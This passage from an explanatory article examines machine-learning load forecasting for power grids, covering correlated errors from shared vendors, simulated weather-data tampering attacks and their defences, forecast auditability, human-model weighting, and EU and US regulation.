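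Retraining a model more often gives it less time to drift. But a model retrained on abnormal months can carry their patterns forward, as happened after the 2020 lockdowns, and it can also learn from an unnoticed meter fault. Running the previous version alongside the new one is an easy safeguard. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* describes the agencies' general advice for AI in operational technology, including human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and safe operating bounds. For load forecasts, a simple bound could be a maximum distance from the regression's forecast, beyond which a person has to approve the number.

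### Neighbours with the same supplier

Weather already makes neighbouring operators' forecast errors correlated. If the operators used the same load model, their errors would become more correlated, and none of them would notice this from its own statistics.

In this invented example, two regions of equal size have the same weather error. At first each uses its own load model. Then both buy the same new model, which is more accurate but makes identical mistakes in both regions.

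| | Two separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical weather error, same in both regions | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical load-model error | 1.7%, independent | 1.4%, identical |
| Typical miss in each region | 1.97% | 1.72% |
| Typical miss for the two regions combined | 1.56% | 1.72% |

Each operator can truthfully report a 13% improvement, while the combined error rises by 10%. Identical mistakes are the extreme case. With a correlation of ρ between the two model errors, the combined miss is

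√(1.0² + 1.4² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

and the pair is worse off than before once ρ passes about 0.5.

There is little public evidence on whether the supply of load models is concentrated enough for this to happen. Itron has worked with operators on three continents. The open model for 53 US grids shows how easily one design could spread, although no operator is known to schedule with it. Large technology companies are also entering the field. Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google in a shift towards AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. These examples don't establish market shares, and no regulator appears to publish which operators buy from whom.

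Operators can also make the same errors without sharing a supplier. A common gap in the training data explains part of the low forecasts during Elliott, whether or not the operators had the same vendor. Conversely, two operators can fine-tune the same vendor's model on their own load and get rather different errors. I would worry more about identical training periods and weather feeds than about a shared vendor. An operator can test for shared errors by comparing its own with its neighbours' on their worst days, and can reduce them by keeping at least one dissimilar model in the blend.

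### Altered weather data

An operator can secure its own model and still depend on weather forecasts from outside companies. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) identified those forecasts as the weak point, because an attacker who alters them can push the load forecast up or down without tampering with the model.

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) simulated attacks on the temperature data that a recurrent network used to forecast Swiss electricity demand. Altering temperatures by no more than 1 °F changed the forecast by over 500 MW in some hours, and alterations of up to 5 °F changed it by over 1,200 MW. The altered temperature curve still looked much like the original, so a person glancing at it might not notice the change.

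Switzerland's load averages roughly 7,000 MW, so 500 MW is about 7% of it. PJM's load changes by about 2% per degree on its hottest days. The network was therefore probably responding to patterns in the temperature data that customers don't respond to, which is a fault in the model as well as a security problem. The figures describe the worst hours, and the researchers tested the model's responses to choose the alterations with the most effect. An outsider would need similar access to the model and control of a weather feed. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) also assumes that the attacker can query the model, though without knowing its design, and it examines the hours after a blackout, when crews use load forecasts to plan which customers to reconnect. All this work is simulation, and no one appears to have documented a real case of tampering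 that changed an operator's load forecast.

The cheapest defence against tampered weather data is to use several feeds. If an attacker alters one of three equally weighted temperature forecasts by 5 °F, the average moves by 1.7 °F. The median stays between the two unaltered forecasts, however large the change. PJM and ISO New England already use several companies' forecasts to guard against ordinary errors, which are much more common than tampering. The same practice protects against tampering unless all the companies draw on the same corrupted source.

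Engineers can also make the model itself more resistant to altered inputs. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) calls adversarial training the most effective approach. In each round of training, the computer looks for the small input changes that would most increase the forecast error, then adjusts the model's coefficients to reduce the error on those altered inputs. This makes the forecast less sensitive to small changes, but usually less accurate on clean data. Another approach, Bayesian inference, gives each coefficient a range of plausible values instead of one, so the forecast includes a measure of its uncertainty.

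Going back to older methods would not remove the risk. The same paper cites an earlier comparison of four load-forecasting algorithms, including a linear model, in which all four could fail easily when someone corrupted their data.

### Why did the forecast move?

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who thought most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why. Wilden also reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. The quotation is one person's judgement about utilities' AI in general, not about load forecasting in particular.

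Keeping records of load forecasts is easy. PJM's 15 models, each producing 168 hourly values at every hourly update, would generate about 60,000 numbers a day, which a modern computer can easily store. If the operator also stores the inputs as they arrived, the version and weights of each model, and every manual change, it can rerun any forecast exactly. But the operator has to decide to keep all these records and to keep the old model versions working.

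Explaining a forecast takes more than a record of it. Suppose an afternoon update raises the forecast load for 17:00 tomorrow from 136,000 to 140,000 MW. The forecaster reruns the model on the morning's inputs, updating one at a time. The new temperature alone adds 2,000 MW and the new humidity alone adds 1,000 MW, but together they add 4,000 MW because they reinforce each other. The remaining 1,000 MW can't be attributed to either input alone. Although this explanation is incomplete, a dispatcher who doubts the new temperature forecast can use it to see that 2,000 to 3,000 MW of the increase depends on temperature.

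Without something of this kind, a forecaster has to judge by intuition how much to trust the model. If the model's errors and the forecaster's are independent, we can calculate how much accuracy a misjudgment loses. The best weight on the model in an average of the two forecasts is then the forecaster's mean squared error divided by the sum of the two mean squared errors.

| | Ordinary day | Unusual day |
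|---|---|---|
| Model's typical miss | 1.5% | 5% |
| Forecaster's typical miss | 3% | 3% |
| Best weight on the model | 80% | 26% |
| Typical miss with the best weight | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Typical miss with the other day's weight | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Overriding the model too often raises the forecast error from 1.3% to 2.2% on most days of the year, while overriding it too seldom raises the error from 2.6% to 4.0% on the days that matter most. Knowing which kind of day to expect may help the control room more than cutting the model's average error by another tenth of a percentage point, so a warning that tomorrow's conditions fall outside the training data helps the forecaster as much as the software.

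Forecasters could also lose skill as they rely more on models. PJM missed the peak by more than 3% on only six days in February and April 2026 combined, so a forecaster who steps in only when the model is badly wrong gets little practice, all of it under pressure. Nobody appears to have measured whether load forecasters lose skill as models improve. Operators could help forecasters stay in practice by replaying Elliott and Fern as drills and by having them write down their own forecast before seeing the model's. Comparing the two forecasts would also show which deserves more weight.

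### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude programs that forecast demand to optimise the grid because, in the Commission's view, other systems handle the core safety functions and these programs have no direct safety role. A program that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdowns counts as high-risk if a member state has designated its user as a critical entity.

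A system's risk category does not change just because a dispatcher approves its output. The European Commission also treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so an operator that connected its load forecast to a program for cutting off customers might have to treat both as high-risk.

The guidelines date from May, and in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition they interpret. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems intended solely to optimise performance or efficiency do not meet the purpose test. The failure test is more open to argument, because a forecast 10% too low on a freezing morning could contribute to power cuts that endanger people. But reserves and other plants would also have to fail, and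 under the draft guidelines, assessors should take backups into account. On balance, an ordinary day-ahead forecast looks safely outside the definition.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties for this group by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The guidelines won't be legally binding, but national authorities will use them as a starting point.

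The CISA guidance is advisory, and the binding North American rules appear not to distinguish learned forecasts from others. TOP-002-5, NERC's cold-weather planning standard, requires a process for a five-day hourly forecast, whatever kind of model produces it. NERC's cybersecurity standards protect computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so they are more likely to cover five-minute dispatch than the next day's load forecast or the weather feed behind it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives recommendations to operators, who still make the decisions.

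New York has gone further on disclosure. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for it, within 60 days, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The commission plans to judge those policies against common governance frameworks. Some of the dangers it lists, such as hallucination, mostly concern language models, but "functional brittleness" is a good description of a load model in unprecedented weather. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions towards goals people set, which would include a neural network from the 1990s and perhaps a plain regression. But the order applies to utilities, and NYISO is regulated mainly by FERC, so the inventories will probably leave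 out the statewide forecast used to schedule New York's plants.
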